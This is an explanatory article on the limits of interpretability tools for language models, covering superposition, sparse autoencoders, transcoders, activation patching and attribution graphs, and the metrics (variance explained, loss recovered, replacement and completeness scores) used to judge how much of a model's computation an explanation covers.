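# Limits of interpretability tools: incomplete coverage, tool artifacts, and how to check an explanation of a model's internals

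## What interpretability tools produce, and two ways their output misleads

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A language model computes its answers with millions or billions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights automatically, and reading them one by one doesn't explain how the model works. Researchers therefore build tools that turn a network's internal numbers into something a person can read, such as a label ("French text"), a diagram of connected parts or a sentence. How much we can conclude from such an explanation depends a good deal on how the tool produced it.

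### Activations and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The activation at one layer and one token is the list of numbers the network holds there while it processes the input. Most language models are transformers, whose layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it, so whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Talking Heads* (2024) traced a case in two language models where early layers write along a few directions of the residual stream and later layers read those directions to suppress certain items in the text.

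Reading an activation one entry, or neuron, at a time seldom works in language models, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and pieces of program code. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition, in which the directions that represent different features overlap. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so a model with more features than dimensions has to let some of them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced this effect in small networks trained on artificial data with sparse features, meaning that each feature was active on few inputs.

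*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours stored in two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for three features in a plane. Suppose red, green and blue are represented by three arrows of length 1 that start at one point, at 120 degrees to each other. If only red is active, reading the activation along the three arrows gives 1 for red and −½ for each of the others, and setting negative readings to zero recovers red exactly. If red and green are active together, each reads as ½. If all three are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no colour is active. The arrangement works well as long as the features are rarely active together.

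Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles will also make every neuron respond to both if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

A probe is a simple classifier. To build one that detects French, a researcher collects activations from passages labeled as French or not French and fits a weighted sum of the entries that separates the two groups. The weights give a direction, and the probe's accuracy measures how well it separates the groups. The researcher must choose the property beforehand, so a probe cannot reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

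A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without the list of properties. It takes in a very large number of activations from one layer and produces a dictionary of directions, many more than the activation has entries. It also produces, for each activation, the few directions needed to rebuild it. In symbols, it approximates an activation *x* by

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b$$

where *d*ⱼ is the *j*-th direction in the dictionary, *b* is a fixed offset, and *z*ⱼ is the strength of the *j*-th entry, which is zero for nearly all entries on any given input. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

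$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that increases with total activity, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Some newer designs drop the penalty and instead fix how many entries may be active at once.

The dictionary's entries are called latents because it still has to be shown that any of them matches a feature of the model. Researchers also choose the number of latents. According to Shi and colleagues, when Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, in 2024, they noted that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features. After an SAE is trained, a person, or more often another language model, labels a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what they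 have in common. An automated interpretability score measures how well this label predicts when the latent is active on other text.

The usual measure of how well an SAE rebuilds activations is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{fraction of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here *x̄* is the average activation, so the denominator is the variance. If the variance is 50 and the squared error averages 10, the score is 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

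Shi and colleagues apply the same formula to single features. Suppose a layer stores two unrelated features in one number, the first as +1 and the second as −1, and each is active on 1% of inputs. A nonlinear probe that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second explains about 99% of the variance of each (1 − 0.01/0.99). The best linear probe explains only half, no matter how rare the features are. Most probes are linear, so a poor probe score does not show that the layer lacks the information.

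A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward part from that part's input, using a sparse set of latents. It can therefore stand in for that part's computation, which makes connections between latents easier to trace. The direct effect of one latent on a later one is the first latent's strength on the current input multiplied by a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. That number describes the transcoders, and it describes the model only to the extent that their predictions are accurate. Researchers use transcoders to build attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the model's output on a single input.

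Activation patching changes the model's computation while it runs. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris". The experimenter runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", copies the activation from one layer, puts it in the same place during the Eiffel Tower run and checks whether the answer moves towards "Rome". The method produces a measured change in behaviour. Ablation and steering work in much the same way, but ablation replaces an activation with zero or an average, and steering adds a chosen vector to it.

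A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. To find one, a researcher chooses a task and a score, patches or ablates many components, and keeps those with the largest effect on the score. The components may be neurons, whole sections of a layer or SAE latents. A newer kind of tool, the natural language autoencoder, returns a description in ordinary sentences instead of a diagram or dictionary.

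### Incomplete coverage and tool artifacts

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains an SAE on a language model and finds a latent that is active only on French passages. Every activating example she looks at is French, so she labels it "French text". She then tests it on 1,000 French passages, and it is active on 500. It is inactive on the others, which are mostly informal messages typed without accents.

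This is incomplete coverage. Coverage is the share of a model's activity or behaviour that an explanation accounts for, and here it is half of what the label implies. The examples could not have revealed the problem, because she chose them from passages on which the latent was active. If she used the latent to detect French text, she would miss half of the French passages. She also could not conclude from an inactive latent that the model had not detected any French.

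Now she repeats the procedure on a network of the same design with random weights. This network has learned nothing, yet she again finds a latent that is active on French passages. French and English passages contain different tokens, and random weights can scramble that difference without erasing it. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can already read many properties of the input from a randomly initialised network. A tool artifact is a pattern that comes from the tool, its training data or its settings rather than from the model under study. The trained model may still have a feature for French, but after finding the second latent, the researcher can no longer cite the first as evidence that training produced one.

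The two faults can occur separately. A latent that caught all 1,000 passages could still turn up in the random network, and one that reflects something the model learned could still miss half the cases. Researchers can find gaps in coverage by examining what the tool left out, and they can test for artifacts by changing the model, the data or the settings and checking whether the pattern changes too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists both problems among the limits of mechanistic explanations, which may be incomplete and "sensitive to modelling assumptions".

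### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

The label "French text" was persuasive, but a persuasive explanation can still be inaccurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper illustrates the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

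Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each of a model's answers, but actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights explained how the model reached its answers.

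An explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because it is simpler than the model and so loses information. There will always be some input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

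### Four claims and the evidence for each

An explanation can be accurate as a modest claim without being accurate as a stronger one, so it helps to know which is intended.

| Claim | In the French example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | The activations reveal whether a passage is French | Accurate prediction on new passages |
| The model uses it | The model's output depends on this information | A change to the activation that changes the output |
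| The model uses it by this mechanism | The latent raises the odds of French words through the particular parts in a diagram | Changes to each part that have the effects the diagram predicts, including in cases nobody used to draw it |
| Nothing else matters | The model has no other route to the same result | Behaviour that survives the removal of everything else and stops without these parts, plus a search for rival routes |

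Experiments on real French neurons show how much the first two rows can differ. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues, whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, found neurons that detect French text in Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 8% in the model with 70 million weights and by 0.2% in the model with 6.9 billion. The larger model clearly holds the information, but the ablated neuron contributes little to how the model uses it.

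Evidence that a model uses some information does not establish the mechanism involved. Shi and colleagues warn that a substitute may preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing the original computation.

Joshi and colleagues published a ladder of this kind, with three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. At the level of association, a researcher observes that certain activations in a layer predict refusal, which supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. At the level of intervention, she changes the activations and the refusal rate changes. This supports a causal claim under the conditions she tested, but does not establish that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold on new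 attacks. At the counterfactual level, she asks whether a different activation would have made the model refuse in one particular run where it complied.

"The information is present" is a claim about association, while "the model uses it" is a claim about intervention. Claims about mechanism and completeness need more than evidence at a higher level, because several rival explanations can fit the same experiments. For example, patching may show that one set of parts is enough to shift the output, even though another set would have worked just as well. Joshi and colleagues treat ruling out such rivals as a separate requirement, which they call identifiability.

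Their top level is the most debatable. They hold that a true counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes, and that ordinary patching lacks one. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with a single activation altered, which seems to answer the counterfactual question for that prompt directly. This objection is weaker for claims about concepts, because an altered activation may carry more than the concept the researcher had in mind. They list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

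In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method allowed, typically by calling a patching result "the circuit". Excluding cases that rest only on conventional phrasing lowers the share to 47%. Language models coded the claims and agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was, and a hedge such as "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the figure as a sign that the findings themselves are unreliable.

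## Measuring how much of a model's activity a feature dictionary accounts for

The French latent in the earlier example missed half of the French passages. A whole dictionary can also have gaps, so a reader given an explanation built from an SAE's latents should first find out how much the SAE left out. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, the loss recovered, or the share of known concepts that have a latent. Each of these numbers can make an SAE look more complete than it is.

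### Variance explained

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs of three sizes on a middle layer of its Claude 3 Sonnet model. According to Shi and colleagues, each explained at least 65% of the variance. The formula for explained variance counts every unit of variance equally, whatever its effect on the model's output, so explaining 65% of the variance doesn't mean capturing 65% of what the layer does.

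Suppose an activation has two unrelated parts. The first has a variance of 90, and later layers ignore it. The second has a variance of 10 and determines the model's answer. An SAE that reconstructs only the first part explains 90% of the variance but loses the information that determines the answer. Reconstructing only the second part would preserve the answer, even though it explains just 10% of the variance.

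Real models show the same mismatch. In a 2024 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues found that the highest-variance direction at one site in a model had no effect on the output after the first token position. An ordinary SAE still used 593 latents for it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. In a 2026 report, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a small part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and a remainder. The small part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. When they replaced it with the small part of a second concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder. Shi and colleagues found no independent replication of this result, and the model is proprietary.

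An SAE can also explain much of the variance without its latents matching the true features. In one synthetic test, SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but most types of SAE found less than a tenth of the true features.

### Loss recovered

A more direct test puts the reconstruction back into the model. The researcher replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's version, lets the later layers run as usual and measures the model's loss on ordinary text. The loss here is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The researcher then compares the damage with the damage from deleting the activation altogether. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use the standard formula:

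$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here *L*model is the loss of the unmodified model, *L*SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and *L*zero is the loss when zeros replace it. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0.

A model might, for example, have a loss of 2.0 when unmodified, 2.4 with the SAE and 12.0 with the layer's activation set to zero. The loss recovered is then 1 − 0.4/10, or 96%. But the model is clearly worse with the SAE, because a loss increase of 0.4 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. The score is high only because zeroing a whole layer's activation raises the loss so much, which makes the denominator large.

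Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 6.0 in the same example, the score would fall to 1 − 0.4/4, or 90%, even though the SAE is the same. Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different reference points are not comparable, and published studies use both.

It is more informative to compare a model that has an SAE inserted with a model that reaches the same loss without one. In 2024, Gao and colleagues put an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute (cited in O'Neill and colleagues).

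Even a reconstruction that leaves the loss unchanged may be unfaithful. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so the model's other predictions can change without affecting it. An SAE can also preserve the model's output while reconstructing the activation poorly, as often happens with end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve that output. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that such an SAE might send the computation along a different path through the network.

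### Known concepts that have a latent

Neither score shows which concepts are missing from the dictionary. To find them, a researcher can list concepts that the model demonstrably has and look for a latent for each. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs when asked. But according to O'Neill and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE for that model, which had 34 million latents.

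Board games allow a more systematic check because the exact position is known at every move. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model that predicts chess moves and measured how well single latents could detect each listed property of the board. Shi and colleagues give the coverage score as 0.48 for the best SAEs and 0.98 for linear probes on the same activations, so the activations contained the information, but the SAEs had not isolated about half of it.

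The comparison with probes is important, since a concept may lack a latent simply because the model represents it badly. The probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 chess strategy concepts, and the SAEs also did worst on those concepts. A high share of concepts found can mislead too, because a list of common concepts will produce a better score than a list of rare ones. The count also depends on how strict the match has to be. The "French text" latent would pass a lenient test but not a strict one.

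### What the reconstruction error contains

Researchers use the term "dark matter" for the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) asked whether it follows any pattern. They studied 329 public SAEs for three open language models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations.

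For each SAE, they fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations. One predicted the error vector, *x* − *x̂*, from the activation *x*. The other predicted only the squared length of the error, which measures how badly the SAE reconstructed the activation. They tested both regressions on the remaining 97,000 activations. Across the SAEs, the first regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and the second explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. The paper summarises these results by saying that about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm can be predicted linearly from the activation.

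A missing latent would produce this kind of predictable error. Suppose the model writes 3 units along a direction for French and the SAE has no latent for it. Those 3 units stay in the error, and a linear map can predict that part of the error correctly every time by reading the same 3 units from the activation. Engels and colleagues infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces of the activations. They also checked whether the regression could be succeeding by correcting for the length of the reconstructions, which for the Gemma SAEs are about 10% shorter than the original activations. In that case the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was around 0.5.

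Shi and colleagues point out that the "about half" figure averages separate scores for each entry of the vector. Entries with little error count as much as entries with a lot, so the average may differ from the share of total error the regression explains. For example, if one entry has an error variance of 9 and a score of 0.2, and another has a variance of 1 and a score of 0.8, the average score is 0.5, but the regression explains only 26% of the total error variance.

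The remaining, nonlinear part of the error is harder to account for. Engels and colleagues argue that it contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. When they trained a new SAE on the nonlinear part alone, it left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for an SAE trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both differences are modest. The nonlinear part could consist of errors the SAE introduces, for example by activating the wrong latents, or of nonlinear functions of the model's features. When they kept the dictionary but replaced the SAE's quick method of choosing latents with a slower search, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5% but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so poor selection explains little of it. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of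 the nonlinear part, so some of it reflects earlier computation.

The reconstruction error also affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of it back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The split also helps explain why larger SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs for one layer of the larger Gemma model and predicted the larger SAE's error on each token by multiplying the smaller SAE's error by a single constant. The predictions were good, although less so when the two SAEs differed greatly in size. Extra latents reduce the linear part of the error because the larger SAE can learn features that the smaller one lacked. For a given token, the nonlinear part stays roughly the same as SAE size increases, so tokens with a large nonlinear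 part have high error at any size.

For that layer, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained. With *w* as the number of latents, Shi and colleagues give it as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,w^{-0.317}$$

On this curve, the error is 0.31 for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 0.22 for one with about a million. Sixty-four times as many latents remove less than a third of the error, and adding more would never bring it below 0.186. This floor is higher than the nonlinear part of the error, so some linearly predictable error would also remain. One proposed explanation is that activations include a dense component, which involves too many directions at once for a few latents to express. The floor is extrapolated from SAEs of the sizes tested, and other methods might not have the same limit. In some other layers, the nonlinear part did shrink a little as SAEs grew.

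### Whether SAE errors do more damage than random errors

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee tested how much SAE reconstruction errors affect the predictions of GPT-2 small, an early open language model. He replaced an activation with its SAE reconstruction and, in a separate run, with a random point at the same distance from the original. For each replacement he measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new next-token probabilities, which is zero if they are the same and grows as they differ more. The SAE reconstruction changed the predictions much more than the random point did, so he called the errors pathological.

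Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the result, but they questioned the comparison with a completely random direction. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. A random direction doesn't reflect this pattern, and a change along it tends to affect the model only weakly. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the original activation by the same distance in the direction of the difference between two unrelated activations. They also tried artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as real ones. Both kinds of change usually altered the predictions about as much as the SAE error did.

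Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect "disappears" with the new comparison, which somewhat overstates the result. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. The evidence also comes from one small model. It does seem clear that an SAE error resembles a natural difference between two texts more than random noise, so a reader who treats the missing 20% of variance as noise will underestimate its effect on the model.

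A preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, examined how SAE errors affect one task in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model has to choose a verb that agrees with a distant subject, as in "The girls that the assistants hate", where "go" is correct and "goes" is not. The researchers replaced the SAE errors at the last token with their averages in all but the last two layers. The score fell to 0.13, where 1 is the full model's performance. They then restored about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, and the score rose to between 0.75 and 0.85.

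So the errors in earlier layers probably carry information needed to compute those later latents. But removing the errors may also push the activations into a range that never occurs in normal use, and the later layers might fail for that reason alone. The researchers did not separate the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### Why rare concepts go missing

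The training objective of an SAE favours common features. If a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens with strength *s* and does not overlap with other features, a latent that captures it reduces the average squared error by about *p* × *s*². At a strength of 2, the reduction is 0.04 for a feature active on 1% of tokens and 0.000000004 for one active on one token in a billion. With a limited number of latents, splitting a common feature into finer variants lowers the training loss far more than learning the rare one, however important the rare one is to the user.

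Anthropic's researchers found that the frequency of a concept predicted whether their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had learned it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) reports that these SAEs had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. Anthropic's researchers suggested that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might require an SAE with a billion latents.

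A larger dictionary would also need to be trained on more text. Shi and colleagues list two studies that trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear an average of 0.5 times in a sample of that size, so the sample would more likely than not contain no examples of it.

### Training an SAE on one subject

If an SAE represents common concepts at the expense of rare ones, one remedy is to train it on text where the rare ones are common. Muhamed and colleagues started with an SAE of 16,384 latents for an earlier Gemma model and a sample of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They used the sample to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web collection, then continued training the SAE on that text. Afterwards, more of the rare physics words were among the words that at least one latent promoted most strongly.

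They also tried a different objective, called tilted empirical risk minimization, which gives more weight to the examples that the SAE handles worst. It replaces the average loss with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

where *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*, *N* is the number of examples and *t* sets how strongly the worst cases count. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.04. With *t* = 2 the tilted loss is about 2.7, so training has much more to gain from fixing the one bad example. Muhamed and colleagues found that this helped the SAE to detect more concepts, at some cost in how precisely each latent could control one.

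In a practical test, specialised SAEs were used to remove gender information from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The classifier had been trained only on male professors and female nurses. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose by 12.5%. However, the latents to remove were chosen using data in which gender and profession were independent, so someone with only the biased data could not have chosen them this way.

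The results also depended on how the training text was collected. An SAE trained on text retrieved by keyword matching did reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions written as instructions. Training repeatedly on the original sample had a similar effect. In both cases, the SAE had apparently adapted to the format of the text as well as its subject.

O'Neill and colleagues trained medical SAEs from scratch on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using 195,000 medical question-and-answer examples (about 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than general SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection and recovered more of the loss. The medical SAEs' latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and sensations of taste, while the clear latents in a general SAE included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

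O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, but their evidence does not show this. The improvement came from the linearly predictable part of the error, while the nonlinear part was larger than in the general SAEs. They also did not count how many of the model's medical concepts had a latent. A specialised SAE helps only when the researcher already knows which subject matters and can find text about it.

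### What a missing latent shows

An SAE can lack a latent for a concept the model has, as happened with some of the London boroughs. So if someone searches an SAE for a latent that represents deception and finds none, they can't conclude that the model has no concept of deception.

The effect on a reader's confidence is easy to estimate. Suppose she was 95% sure beforehand that the model has the concept, which is reasonable for a model trained on a great deal of human writing. Suppose also that an SAE misses 40% of the concepts a model has, as with the boroughs, and never has a latent for a concept the model lacks. After the failed search, her confidence should be

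$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.4}{0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 1} \approx 0.88$$

The search has moved her from 95% to 88%. Nobody has measured the true miss rate for deception, which may be higher or lower than 40%.

A search for a concept's latent can fail solely because of the text the SAE was trained on. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on general text had no latents for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data did. A concept may also be spread over several latents, or its latent may not activate on some inputs because a more specific latent activates instead, which is called feature absorption.

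A better test is to train a probe on the model's activations for text with and without deception, as Karvonen and colleagues did for chess. If the probe works on examples that differ from the training set in topic and wording, the activations contain information about deception whether or not the SAE has a latent for it. If the probe fails too, that is stronger evidence that the information is absent, although a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form.

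## Finding the gaps in an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how a language model arrived at one next token on one prompt. It is built from a dictionary of latents, so it can't show a concept that has no latent in that dictionary. It can be incomplete in other ways too. Some of its gaps appear as nodes that nobody can interpret, while others aren't visible in the graph.

### How researchers build the graph

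*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

Each layer of a transformer normally has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes the information at each token. The first step is to replace the MLPs. An ordinary transcoder stands in for the MLP of a single layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all the layers together. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The CLT's prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

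$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where *a*ᵏ lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer *k*, and *W*ᵏ→ˡ holds the weights with which they write to layer ℓ. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the CLT produces a replacement model. It can run on any text, but errors at one layer affect the input to the next and can grow. For each prompt they want to study, the researchers therefore build a more exact version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier token, and the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. They freeze both at the recorded values.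 Wherever the CLT's prediction differs from the true MLP output, they add the difference back as a constant. Each constant becomes an error node, with one for every layer and token.

With these values frozen, the direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product, as it is for ordinary transcoders:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here *a*ₛ is the source latent's strength, and the weight *w* includes the frozen attention, so *w* holds only for this prompt. The contributions from all sources add up to the target's total input, which must pass a threshold for the target to be active. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likely next tokens, and its edges are these contributions. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

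Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and keep those that together account for roughly 80% of that influence. Among the remaining edges, they keep those that carry about 98% of the influence. A person then labels each surviving latent by examining the text that activates it, and groups latents with similar roles into a supernode. Most published diagrams show supernodes instead of individual latents.

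### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on the prompt it was built for. This match would hold for any transcoder, however bad, so it isn't strong evidence for the graph.

Suppose one entry of an MLP's output is 10 and the CLT predicts 7. The error node supplies the missing 3. It would supply 10 if the CLT predicted 0, and 50 if the CLT predicted −40. The total is always correct because the researchers compute the error by subtracting the CLT's prediction from the MLP's actual output.

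The local replacement model also matches the original only on the prompt for which the errors were calculated. On a second prompt, the true value might be 4 and the CLT's prediction 6. Adding the old error of 3 gives 9, which is further from the truth than the CLT's prediction alone. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds such graphs for open models, gives the same reason for this limit. Even a CLT with no error could produce the right outputs through different computations from the original model's.

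### The replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes can hide any amount of failure, so a reader needs to know how much of the graph depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. For both, they take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node, so that each node's inputs become shares that sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of the shares along it.

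The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through latents. The completeness score is more lenient. It takes the share of each node's direct input that comes from anything other than an error node, and averages these shares with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the two scores as

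$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v} f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

where *B*ₜ,ᵥ is the influence of node *v* on the output *t* along all paths, *e* runs over the prompt's tokens, and *f*ᵥ is the share of *v*'s direct input that does not come from error nodes. The second sum covers the latents and the output itself, which has a weight of 1.

An invented graph with five nodes shows how the scores differ. The prompt is "The capital of Texas is" and the output is "Austin". A path leads from the token "Texas" to a "Texas" latent, then to a "say Austin" latent, then to the output. The fifth node combines all the errors.

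| Receiving node | Input along the path | Input from error | Share not from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" latent | +9 | +1 | 0.9 |
| "say Austin" latent | +6 | −4 | 0.6 |
| Output "Austin" | +8 | +2 | 0.8 |

The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. The other 0.57 of the influence starts at the error node. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1, the "say Austin" latent 0.8, and the "Texas" latent 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The score is therefore

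$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.48 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.8 + 0.48} \approx 0.75$$

So the graph is 75% complete by one measure, yet less than half of the influence traces back to the prompt. The error of −4 counts as much as an error of +4 would, because the scores don't depend on whether an input pushes towards the answer or away from it.

Long chains lower the replacement score but not necessarily the completeness score. If every node in a chain receives 80% of its input from the node before it and the rest from errors, the completeness score is 0.8 at any length, while the replacement score falls to 0.51 after three steps and 0.26 after six.

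A difference in path length probably explains the replacement scores that Ameisen and colleagues reported for one prompt. A CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The CLT's paths tend to be shorter because one latent can write to many layers. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the ordinary transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the reported replacement scores. This is only a rough check because it combines figures from two prompts.

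### Scores for current transcoders

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four CLT designs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model. The designs differ in how they limit the number of active latents. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold it must exceed to be active. Per-Layer TopK keeps the same number of latents at every layer, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest across all layers. Cross-Layer BatchTopK sets one limit for all the tokens in a training batch combined, then uses fixed thresholds after training. The scores are averages over 100 prompts, excluding those whose next token was easy to predict.

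| Design | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best design, 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, so a completeness of 0.90 does not mean that only a tenth of the computation is missing.

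The differences between designs are small, and a higher score does not always mean a more accurate transcoder. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more paths around the error nodes. Comparisons of two graphs' scores should therefore take into account how many latents were active in each. Neither score measures whether the labels are correct.

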